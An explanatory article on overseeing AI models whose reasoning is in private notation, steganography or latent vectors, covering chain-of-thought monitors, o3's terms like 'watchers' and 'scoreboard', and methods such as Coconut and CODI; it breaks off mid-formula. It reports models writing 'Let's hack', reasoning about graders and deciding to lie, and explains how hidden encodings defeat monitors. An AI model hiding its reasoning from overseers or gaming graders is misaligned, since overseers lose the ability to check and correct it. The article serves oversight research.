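# Overseeing an AI model when only that model can read its own encoding

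## What does it mean that only the model can read its own encoding?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and their developers read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This oversight needs a reader other than the model. If the reasoning is in a private shorthand, lists of numbers or a language the reader never learned, the developers still have a record of it, but the model they are trying to check may be the only one that can explain it.

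### Language models and their written reasoning

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. To predict each token, the model passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns long lists of numbers, called activations, into new ones. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, activations can pass only from earlier layers to later ones, and only the token the model has just produced goes back to the first layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps in a row a model can carry out before it has to produce a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that the largest current models probably have around 100 layers.

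For longer problems, the model needs a scratchpad where it can write down an intermediate result and read it back as fresh input. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to noting down one's working in a hard maths problem. The text that a model writes for itself between receiving a task and answering is its chain of thought, or CoT. A trace is the record of a model's reasoning on one task, whether in text or in numbers, and its encoding is the system of signs used to write it. Developers have mostly relied on plain English as the encoding. This was partly luck, because researchers a decade earlier expected capable AI agents to reason in number vectors that nobody could inspect, as Korbak (2025) recalls in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*.

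A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's reasoning or actions to spot misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated version, in which a program reads the model's reasoning trace and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, swap it for a safer one or look more closely. The method works because models that misbehave often write down what they are about to do. The paper cites traces with phrases as blunt as "Let's hack".

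People can read traces when there are few of them. At the scale of a deployed product, Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, expects trusted AI systems to read them. A system is "trusted" if overseers have good grounds to think it is not working against them. Those grounds can be extensive testing or the system's weakness, since a model too limited to plan a deception is a fairly safe monitor. But a weak model also reads less well, and may be unable to read an encoding that a strong model handles easily.

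The transformer's design does not guarantee that a model's chain of thought will be readable. Korbak and colleagues argue that on sufficiently hard tasks, some of the information the model uses must pass through the chain of thought. But they add that tokens could in principle carry meanings very different from their ordinary ones, which would defeat most monitoring. They think current models mostly avoid this because their training began with human-written text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent, based on two proxies it acknowledges are imperfect.

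### Who else could read the trace?

The simplest case is a written notation that has moved away from ordinary language through compression or invention. Schulz compares reading it to meeting an unknown language in which the characters are familiar and some strings may look like words, but the meaning is opaque. OpenAI's o3 model already used some ordinary terms in non-standard ways. Another copy of the same model can presumably read such a notation, and perhaps a closely related model or a patient analyst with enough examples can too. Under Schulz's definition, a notation still counts as a private language even if an outsider could translate it with a large collection of traces.

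Latent reasoning is even harder for an outsider to read. The model carries out several steps of reasoning in its activations, feeding them back into its own layers without turning them into words (this is informally called neuralese). An overseer could record a series of vectors, each thousands of numbers long. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's Astra model leaves less of its thinking visible. The model itself, a copy of it, a separate model trained to translate, or researchers with tools for analysing activations might be able to read the vectors. One simple tool matches each vector to the tokens nearest to it, but *Reflections on Neuralese* warns that this recovers only a lossy, compressed version, because many points in the space of activations have no short equivalent in words. *An idea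 for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes a passage from the forecasting scenario AI 2027 in which researchers either ask the model to translate its own thoughts or puzzle over the numbers with limited tools.

Rare languages are a different case because some people can read the trace. If a model reasons in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training AI models, any literate speaker could follow the trace, and so could another strong model. But the weak monitor, which is the model that overseers trust and can afford to run on millions of traces, may not be able to. Overseers could hire speakers for a handful of investigations, but probably not for continuous monitoring.

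The claim that only the model can read its encoding is seldom strictly true, and usually means that overseers have no other reader they trust and can use in time. That can change when a better monitor arrives, and the best reader may not be human. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests research on AI monitors that understand traces people can't. Schulz warns that people who rely on such a monitor may have to trust its reports without being able to check them.

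### Unreadable, untrue and hidden

An encoding that only the model can read is a different problem from a reasoning trace that anyone can read but that is false or incomplete. A model may reach its answer for reasons it never mentions, or write a plausible justification afterward. Korbak and colleagues point out that even on hard tasks, the written part may contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the activations. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* scores legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) separately from coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer).

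The other is steganography, which means hiding a message in text that looks ordinary. A model could store a fact in its choice between two synonyms. The monitor can understand every sentence of the trace without noticing the hidden message. The literature uses the term loosely. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning interchangeably, and some of its experiments involve ciphers that are clearly not normal prose.

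Schulz sorts difficult traces with two questions. Can you tell that something is going on in the trace that you do not understand? If the model explained its reasoning as clearly as possible, would you understand it then? For steganography, the answer to the first question is no. For a private notation, both answers are yes. If you would not understand even the clearest explanation, Schulz calls this alien reasoning and compares it to a layperson reading a proof in very abstract mathematics. Translation does not help much in that case because the reader lacks the concepts. Schulz notes that a trace can combine these problems.

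When only the model can read its own encoding, the overseers know that they cannot read the trace, and a good translation would let them. But the translation would only make the trace readable. If the original trace left out the real motive, even a perfect English version would leave it out.

### How much can a given reader use?

"Can read" is vague, and there is a way to make it exact. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure the information in a message relative to the abilities of whoever receives it. Let $Y$ be what the reader wants to know, such as whether the model intends to cheat, and let $X$ be the trace. The reader has a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that it is able to apply. Each rule $f$ takes a trace and returns a probability for every possible value of $Y$. The reader's remaining uncertainty is

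$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

The term in brackets is a penalty for surprise. It is 0 when the rule gave probability 1 to what turned out to be true, 1 when it gave one half, and it climbs steeply as the probability nears zero. The formula averages that penalty over many cases and takes the lowest average that any rule in the reader's set can reach. Usable information is the amount by which the trace lowers it:

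$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for having no trace at all. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The definition also requires that the reader can always ignore the trace, so the average never falls below zero. On a single message it can, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, when the reader would have predicted better without looking.

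If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, the measure becomes Shannon's mutual information, which ignores the reader's limits. Decoding a message can increase its usable information but not its Shannon information. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that no operation on a message can increase its Shannon information about anything else. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with RSA encryption. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the plain text from the encrypted text and the public key, so both versions carry the same Shannon information. A real reader gets roughly nothing from the encrypted version and a good deal from the plain one, because decryption performs a computation that none of the reader's own rules could.

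Suppose a model makes a yes/no decision with even odds and records it as one digit. It first tosses a fair coin, and the result is its key. On heads it writes 1 for yes and 0 for no, and on tails it swaps them. Before seeing the digit, a reader can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, for an average penalty of 1 bit.

A reader with the key undoes the swap and gives probability 1 to the right answer. The penalty is 0 bits, so the digit is worth 1 − 0 = 1 bit to that reader. A reader without the key who sees a 1 can't tell whether it means yes (the coin came up heads) or no (it came up tails), and the two are equally likely. The best forecast is still one half for each answer and the penalty is still 1 bit, so the digit is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If this reader instead gives yes a probability of 90 percent after seeing the 1, the average penalty rises to about 1.74 bits.

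If someone with the key correctly announces the decision in plain words, a reader without the key gains the whole bit of information. But that reader cannot check the announcement against the trace, because the digit 1 fits "yes" and "no" equally well.

With a fresh coin toss for every trace, even a reader with unlimited computing power could not infer the decision from the digit alone, because the two are statistically independent. If the model always used the same key, a reader could work it out by comparing enough old traces with the decisions that followed. The encodings that models learn in training are probably closer to a fixed key, since the same network has to read them across tasks, and this gives outside decoders a consistent pattern to learn from.

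Anwar and colleagues built something close to the fixed key. They trained one model to track coin flips while writing "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a second model with a larger codebook in which "East" could also mean heads and "West" tails. They then measured how much each model's traces improved the accuracy of different readers. A model with no training in the codewords missed 92 percent of the benefit that the large-codebook model drew from its own traces, while a model that knew only "Sun" and "Moon" missed 29 percent. When the untrained model read the Sun-and-Moon model's traces, it missed 70 percent, even though it lacked only two codewords, the same number that the Sun-and-Moon model lacked when reading the large-codebook traces. The number of unfamiliar words is evidently a poor guide to how much a reader loses, so one has to test the reader.

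A model's general ability also doesn't reliably predict how well it can read another model's encoding. In a separate experiment, the same researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a substitution cipher and asked other models to recover a secret from the traces. Readers based on GPT-4.1 came closer to matching the cipher-trained model than readers based on the newer GPT-5 did. The researchers suggest that this may be because models in the same family share habits, or because the newer model has stricter guardrails. In the coin-flip task, readers with a larger budget for reasoning also recovered the codebook more often.

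Whether a trace is readable also depends on what the reader wants to learn from it. The team scrambled the letters of some traces and left the digits alone. Readers could still use the numbers to predict the answers to maths problems, but they became much worse at spotting the model's remarks that it was being evaluated. An overseer will usually care more about those remarks than about the maths answers.

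*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) splits a monitor's possible error into two parts. The "information gap" is the mismatch between what the monitor expects the model to do, given the trace, and what the model tends to do. The "elicitation error" is the monitor's failure to recognise misbehaviour even when it knows the model's output. If the monitored model acts as its own monitor, the information gap is zero by construction, because the model predicts its own behaviour with its own network. This is the formal argument for self-translation, in which the monitored model, or a copy of it, decodes its own trace. The result concerns the model's ability to read the trace, and assumes that its reading reaches the overseers unaltered.

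Overseers can respond to such an encoding in three ways. They can forbid it, by rejecting a model design whose reasoning they cannot monitor or by returning to an earlier version whose traces were still legible. They can try to decode it, using the model itself or a separate translator, which in Schulz's proposal would run only when someone needs to monitor the reasoning. Or they can accept the encoding, with less oversight than legible text would allow, and rely more on other evidence, such as the model's actions.

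## How does a model's written reasoning become unreadable to others?

A language model learns to write from human text, so its first chains of thought look roughly like a person's written reasoning. They change later, during reinforcement learning, when the model makes many attempts at each problem and the training software adjusts it to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends on whether the final answer is right, and sometimes on how few tokens the model used. Developers can add a reward for readable text, such as one for staying in a single language. Without one, the score doesn't depend on whether anyone else could follow the reasoning.

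### What the training rewards

A common method called GRPO shows how an odd word can spread. The model makes $K$ attempts at one problem and a grader gives attempt $k$ a reward $R_k$. The software then works out how much better or worse that attempt was than the rest of the group:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}$$

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) uses a version in which this number applies to every token in the attempt. All of those tokens become more likely if $A_k$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

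Suppose the model makes four attempts, two right with a reward of 1 and two wrong with a reward of 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right attempts get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If one of the right attempts calls the grading program "the scoreboard", training reinforces that word as much as the step that solved the problem. A word that appears equally often in right and wrong attempts should be reinforced about as often as it is discouraged, but chance can make it more common for a while, and the reward does nothing to reverse that. A word that helps the model a little will steadily become more common. In both cases, someone reading the traces sees only a strange word becoming more common.

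Many training recipes, including this one, also penalise the model for moving too far from the version that entered reinforcement learning. Of the pressures in training, this penalty comes closest to keeping the trace in ordinary English. But it rewards resemblance to the starting model, so if that model already writes strangely, the penalty helps to preserve the strangeness.

*On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, an essay for general readers, compares changes in a model's written reasoning with the way human languages change. The Old English *gesælig*, which meant something like "blessed by providence", took about a thousand years to become "silly", because at each step children still had to understand their parents and merchants their customers. A chain of thought has no such listeners, but the model does have to use what it wrote a moment ago. That should keep the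 notation consistent enough for the model, but it doesn't keep it readable to anyone else.

Training can make an unscored part of a model's output worse while the scored part improves. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) measured a small example of this. A vision model reasoned about an image, named the object it was looking for and drew a box around it, and was rewarded only for how well the box fitted. After 500 training steps the model drew more correct boxes, but the share of test samples with a correct box and the wrong object category rose from 4.01 to 4.98 percent. Part of that rise comes from the larger number of correct boxes, but the mismatch rate among correct boxes also rose, from 6.54 to 7.94 percent. This is a drift in content, and the text may well have stayed readable. It suggests that rewarding good answers is not enough to keep the reasoning from getting worse.

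Length penalties add a more direct pressure. Every token takes computing time and makes the user wait, so developers have a reason to reward short traces. Suppose a correct answer gets 1 point, minus 0.001 for each token. A clear 400-token trace scores 0.6 and a clipped 150-token trace scores 0.85. If these are the only two attempts, the clear trace falls below the mean of 0.725, so training makes it less likely even though its answer was right.

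Reasoning can be shortened without becoming obscure. *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) divides reasoning tokens into recurring phrases that hold the reasoning together and problem-specific content that moves it towards a solution. A model could cut many tokens by shortening the recurring phrases. But a penalty based only on token count rewards the model equally for dropping filler and for dropping the words an outsider would need to understand a symbol.

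The third route is inheritance, in which a developer may train a new model on an older model's traces before reinforcement learning begins. The new model is trained to reproduce the old text, so it learns any garbled words too. One participant in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suspects that OpenAI trained its GPT-5 series largely on traces from o3 to save time, and that this is why the newer models kept some of o3's habits. Another asks why OpenAI would not have filtered out the strange traces first, and suggests that nearly all of them may have contained some oddity. All of this is conjecture about OpenAI's private methods. Inheritance can also pass on good habits, and participants offer it as one explanation for the plain English in the traces of Anthropic's Claude models.

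### The vocabulary of o3

The best-documented case is o3, from 2025. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, follows the model through a period of reinforcement learning before any safety training. They found that o3 increasingly used its own terms, such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", when reasoning about how a task was graded or watched.

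o3 rarely used these words early in training. Later it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the prompt's scenario, such as whoever might be checking the answer. A term's meaning could also change during training. "Redwood", from the name of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, became a loose label for anything related to deception, evaluation or alignment. Across five tests for scheming, the model used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

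Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to do a lot of manual reading to find these terms, because a sentence about "watchers" looks ordinary. A keyword filter for "grader" or "monitor" would miss it. A language model monitor might guess the meaning from context, but a glossary compiled at one point in training could be wrong a few weeks later.

Other words in o3's traces are plainly out of place. The essay on Thinkish quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from a trace in which the model was deciding to lie about scientific data. Such words also appear outside contrived tests of honesty. A participant in the discussion *The unintelligibility is ours* points to published counts in which they were more common on hard science questions than in the tests for scheming, and in which "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text.

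### Private notation or leftover noise?

One participant in that discussion, who had helped to analyse o3's traces, compares the reasoning from before safety training to the notes he types on his phone. His shorthand has changed with use, and probably nobody else could read it. On this view, a strange word like "watchers" has a meaning that the model relies on, and an overseer who learned the vocabulary would understand the trace better.

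Other participants think the unreadable text is left over from a badly constrained training process. An efficient notation would hardly need "disclaim" twice in a row, and in one trace the model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on. The essay also suggests that a model's apparent shorthand may imitate the look of human shorthand without saving the model anything.

The two sides may be describing different words. The participant who had worked on o3 said the extreme repetitions came almost entirely from the later safety training, in which OpenAI trained the model on example traces. Before that stage, the traces showed shifted meanings but few such repetitions. This fits a mixed reading, in which "watchers" is a working term and "disclaim disclaim" is mostly noise. The evidence seems to me to favour that reading.

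Researchers still disagree about whether models' reasoning drifts away from normal English by default. Sceptics say o3 is an outlier. Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models all write something much closer to normal English, and some of them are more capable than o3 or probably went through more reinforcement learning. If heavy training on answers reliably produced o3's style, the sceptics would expect another company to have run into it by now.

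Defenders of the theory reply that other companies may have trained their models to write readable traces, in which case their readability shows nothing about the default. Their main example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason without first studying worked examples. Its traces mixed languages, and DeepSeek added worked examples when it built the successor, R1. The sceptics answer that if every readable model counts as secretly corrected, no observation could count against the theory. That's a fair complaint. R1-Zero is evidence that answer-only training can damage readability, but it doesn't show that the damage would reach o3's level, and one of the sceptics found even R1-Zero far more readable than o3.

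An overseer can test any given model directly by removing or scrambling the odd passages and seeing whether its answers get worse. Asking the model what it meant is less straightforward. One participant found that models seemed confused by these words when they appeared in a prompt. Another objected that reading a prompt and continuing one's own reasoning are separate channels, so confusion in the first is little evidence about the second. Either way, an overseer can't assume that a fresh copy of the model will read a strange trace as the original did.

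### How widespread is the problem?

Most models that outsiders have been able to check write readable reasoning traces on ordinary benchmarks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a Google DeepMind paper, used a language model to grade traces from five reasoning models on difficult questions, on a scale from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). Converted to percentages, the average legibility scores were 99.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 99.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 99.7 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, 99.2 for DeepSeek-R1 and 97.3 for Qwen3 235B. No trace scored below 2 out of 4. Most deductions were for circular or convoluted reasoning, and only DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to another language.

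The researchers had first checked that the grader could recognise bad text. They rewrote good traces in simple codes, in an invented language and in the odd style reported from OpenAI's models, and the scores fell to between 0 and 50 percent. The high marks are therefore some evidence that the original traces were readable. But the study covered only correct answers to benchmark questions, and o3 was not among the five models. A trace that used "scoreboard" with a private meaning might also score a full 4, since every sentence would appear to make sense.

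Reports conflict on whether the models that followed o3 became easier to read. The essay on Thinkish describes GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as progressively more readable and suggests that this may be the result of deliberate correction. A participant in the LessWrong discussion thinks that published snippets from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still look much like o3. The participant also quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, where 0.55 percent of reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times GPT-5's 0.016 percent. The evaluation group Apollo Research reported that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for the English ones and became more frequent when the model was stuck in a loop.

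Later in 2026, OpenAI published a report on misaligned agents that printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, presume that OpenAI did this because readers would have struggled with the originals. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model as legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation, although harder to monitor than that of earlier models. These statements are difficult to compare because Google DeepMind reports a legibility score on the kind of 0-to-4 scale that Davies and Bearman want every developer to use, while the other companies define and measure legibility in their own ways.

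OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessors, partly because it can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. That doesn't establish that it writes in a private notation, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence of hidden messages in the text it does write. There is one second-hand report of a compact notation, in the article *GPT-6 Astra: More Efficient Reasoning, Harder to Audit?*, which says the benchmark organisation ARC Prize saw Astra make short symbolic notes to track a game's rules, its current state and the model's plans. The article points out that such notes can be precise and still intelligible, as chess notation is.

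### Giving a model new symbols on purpose

In all these cases the notation appeared as a side effect, but Ramji and colleagues at IBM Research set out to create one. Their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary, labelled A, B, C and so on, and trains the model to reason in them before it answers in ordinary language. In the paper's illustration, the model works out the distance between two towns from a car's speeds and the total travel time. In a conventional trace, it sets up an equation and solves it in eight steps. With Abstract Chain-of-Thought, it writes 13 labels, beginning C, AE, F, and then gives the same answer, 120 km.

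At first the new tokens mean nothing even to the model, because their internal representations start as random numbers. The model then learns to use them in two stages of training.

The first stage is a warm-up of three rounds. In the first half of each round, the model sees a problem, a worked solution in English, a string of abstract tokens and the correct answer, in that order. The researchers block the model from looking back at the English solution while it produces the answer, so information from that solution can reach the answer only through the positions of the abstract tokens. These tokens are random in the first round. In later rounds, the model generates them after reading the problem and the English solution. In the second half of each round, the model generates abstract tokens from the problem alone, then trains on those tokens together with the correct answer.

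The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The model writes up to 128 abstract tokens and then an answer, and another language model grades the result. This training makes token strings that lead to better answers more likely, without specifying what any token should stand for.

The researchers compared the finished model with the same model trained to reason in English, also with reinforcement learning. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Token counts are averages per question and include the answer.

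| Test | English reasoning: score | Tokens | Abstract reasoning: score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 58.4 | 496 | 60.8 | 225 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

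The paper's headline figure of 11.6 times fewer tokens comes from the first row. Before any of this training, the model scored 82.4 on MATH-500 with 1,205 tokens. Reinforcement learning without the warm-up left its score at 82.0, so the model doesn't easily find a use for meaningless symbols by trial and error. Two other small models showed a similar pattern.

If the cap of 128 abstract tokens also applied to AIME, well over 3,000 of the 3,438 tokens in that row must have been ordinary text in the answer. The model was therefore probably still doing much of its working on the hardest problems in words that a person could read. The researchers also ran Qwen3 with its "thinking mode" switched off, so the table doesn't show how the method would compare with a model reasoning at full length.

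The abstract tokens contribute to the model's performance. Shuffling their order lowered its MATH-500 score from 90.6 to 82.8, roughly the untrained model's score, and cutting the trace off after 32 tokens lowered it to 84.6. The model also came to use a few tokens very often and most of them seldom, in a pattern resembling word frequencies in natural languages. The researchers take this as a sign that it reuses meaningful units. The shuffling result is much better evidence, since processes with no meaning can produce the same kind of frequency curve.

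The researchers leave open what the individual tokens mean, deferring that question to future work. They suggest that the short traces could give monitors something new to study, and recommend the method for settings where people don't need to read the intermediate reasoning. In a later blog post, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo write that an analysis of the added risk of misuse should inform how developers deploy such systems.

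### Which notations would be hardest to learn?

No study mentioned here tests the same readers on all of these notations, so any ranking of them has to be based on what an outsider would need to work out to read each one.

Abbreviations for stock phrases should be the easiest to decode. If a code always replaces the same English phrase, a list of the replacements restores the text, and a developer who introduced the codes already has the list. Simple ciphers come next, because one rule decodes every trace. Drift is unlikely to produce them, since models in 2025 struggled to reason in ciphers, according to the title of a paper by Guo and colleagues in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*. Foreign words scattered through English sentences are about as easy to decode as simple ciphers, at least when they come from a language with good dictionaries.

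Compact symbolic notes take more effort to read because the reader has to infer what each symbol stands for, and the model may choose different symbols next time. But notes about a game refer to things the reader can check, such as the position on the board, so the reader will soon find that a wrong guess doesn't match them.

Ordinary words that a model uses with private meanings are harder to decode than they look. The surrounding English offers clues, but it also makes a wrong reading plausible, so a reader may never notice the private meanings. If those meanings shift during training, examples from an earlier version of the model can also mislead.

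I would rank the abstract tokens as the hardest to read. They have no previous meaning and no English around them, and a token may not correspond to any single word or idea. A list of definitions might not be enough, even if someone could write one. During the warm-up, information from the English solution reaches the answer through both the choice of token and the activations at each token's position. Each choice among 64 symbols carries at most 6 bits, so the choices in a full trace of 128 tokens carry at most 768 bits, about as much as a 96-character line of plain text. The activations can hold far more.

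A developer trying to decode the tokens would still have some advantages over someone deciphering an unknown human script. The vocabulary is small and fixed, the developer can generate as many traces as needed, and the warm-up produces abstract strings alongside English solutions to the same problems. The developer could start building a translator from those pairs, though reinforcement learning may later change how the model uses the tokens.

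Degenerate loops don't fit in this order, since there may be nothing in them to learn. An outsider who fails to decode a passage can't tell from that failure whether the passage was noise or a code that needed more examples. Only experiments on the model, like the shuffling test, can distinguish the two.

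## How can a model reason without writing anything?

Abstract Chain-of-Thought still produces a string of symbols. A model can reason without any symbols if its activations pass directly from one step of reasoning to the next. A standard transformer has no route for this, so it can't develop during training the way o3's vocabulary did. Developers have to build the route, and several research groups have done so.

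### The narrow way back

In a standard transformer, activations only move up through the layers, even when they are stored for later tokens to use. Suppose a 60-layer model has computed an intermediate result by layer 40. Layers 41 to 60 can use that result, for this token and for later ones, but layers 1 to 40 cannot. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) call such a result "depth-frozen" in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. To process it through more than 20 further layers, the model has to write it out as a token.

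A token can carry much less information than a vector from the model's top layer. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token carries at most about 17 bits, according to *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026). A top-layer vector of 8,192 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold 131,072 bits. The model may use only a little of that capacity, but the difference helps explain why researchers would rather feed the vector back into the model.

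Let $f$ be the whole stack of layers, $h_t$ the activations that leave the top layer at step $t$, and $e(x_t)$ the vector that represents token $x_t$. Leaving out the stored activations from earlier steps, which both kinds of model use, a standard model computes

$$h_t = f\big(e(x_t)\big), \qquad \text{with } x_t \text{ picked using } h_{t-1}$$

and a latent reasoner computes

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1})$$

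The latent reasoner never picks a word, so there is no text for anyone to read.

### Replacing written steps with vectors

The second equation is the core of Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought), a method developed at Meta and presented in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024). A marker token switches the model into latent mode, where it runs on its own vectors for a set number of steps. Another marker then switches it back to text for the answer.

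The model doesn't learn to do this from questions and answers alone. Trained that way, it solved 14.4 percent of the problems in GSM8k, a set of school maths questions, which was slightly worse than answering straight away. So the researchers first trained it on written solutions, then gradually replaced the written steps with vectors, starting with the first step, then the first two, and so on until none remained. At each stage they scored only the remaining text. This rewards a vector for helping the model predict what comes next, not for preserving the sentence it replaced, so an overseer can't assume that a given vector holds a given step of the old solution.

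The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, after different kinds of training.

| Training | GSM8k (school maths) | ProntoQA (logic) | ProsQA (logic with more dead ends) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's stages, with filler tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
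| Straight to the answer | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |

Coconut was also much shorter. It averaged 8.2 tokens on GSM8k against 25.0 for written reasoning, and 14.2 against 49.4 on ProsQA.

Hao and colleagues explain the ProsQA result by arguing that a vector can keep several possible next steps open, while a written step commits the model to one. Their controls make this doubtful as an explanation of the score. A model given the same staged training with meaningless filler tokens did almost as well, and so did one with nothing in place of the steps, so the training seems to account for nearly all of the gain. GSM8k provides better evidence that the vectors help, because they beat filler tokens by 10 points there, though they still fell well short of written reasoning.

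Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, closed most of that gap with a different kind of training, in which one model works on each problem in two roles. As the teacher, it learns from a full written solution. As the student, it gets only the question and six latent steps. Training pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's at a single place, the token just before the answer, by shrinking the distance

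$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \big| h^{l}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{l}_{\text{student}} \big|$$

where $M$ is the number of layers and $h^l$ the activations at layer $l$. By that token the teacher's activations reflect the solution it has read, so the student learns to reach a similar internal state without the text.

With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7 percent on GSM8k, compared with 44.1 percent for written reasoning. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 55.6 and 61.6 percent. The wider gap with the larger model is a bad sign for scaling the method up, although two small models are too few to show a trend. CODI ran about 2.7 times as fast as reasoning in bare equations and 5.9 times as fast as reasoning in full sentences.

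### Adding a silent channel to the text

Coconut and CODI give up the written steps. The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues keeps them and sends the vector back as well. The model picks a word as usual, and the next input combines that word with the previous top-layer activations:

$$h_t = f\Big( W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma\big(W^G e(x_t)\big) \Big)$$

Here $W^H$ and $W^G$ are tables of numbers that the model learns in training, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In effect, the word controls how much of each number in the vector gets through.

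An overseer would still see an ordinary chain of thought. But the model no longer has to put an intermediate result into words before building on it, so some of its reasoning may happen alongside the text without appearing in it.

The feedback adds less than 1 percent to the computation for each generated token. Training is harder because each step now depends on the one before, so the software can no longer process a whole text at once. Instead, the researchers ran the text through the model several times, each time feeding in the activations from the previous pass, shifted along by one token. They used these extra passes only in the last quarter of training. When the model was trained with at most two passes, the feedback became unstable if it ran for longer than it had in training. Using three passes on 3 percent of the batches fixed this.

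The next table gives scores for one-billion-parameter models after they had learned to follow instructions.

| Test | Standard, 400 billion training tokens | Latent feedback, 400 billion | Latent feedback, prompt processed twice | Standard, 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 68.4 | 71.0 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 46.4 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 44.9 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
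| MBPP (coding) | 40.3 | 40.6 | 41.7 | 41.9 |

The gains are a few points at most. Training with the extra passes also used 28 percent more compute than training the 400-billion-token standard model, so the feedback may not account for all of the gains. Before instruction training, the model often wrote shorter reasoning when the feedback was on. The effect weakened afterwards, and the researchers suspect this is because the training examples came from models that reason word by word.

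Two 2026 papers build on the idea. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* uses a simpler formula that adds the returning vector to the word's own vector. *Attention Latent Feedback* sends back outputs from inside the stack as well as from the top.

### Repeating layers before each word

A looped transformer sends activations back down too, but it does so before it picks the next token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers turn the text into vectors $e$, a block $R$ of four layers repeats, and two more layers turn the result into a prediction. The repeated part is

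$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, r$$

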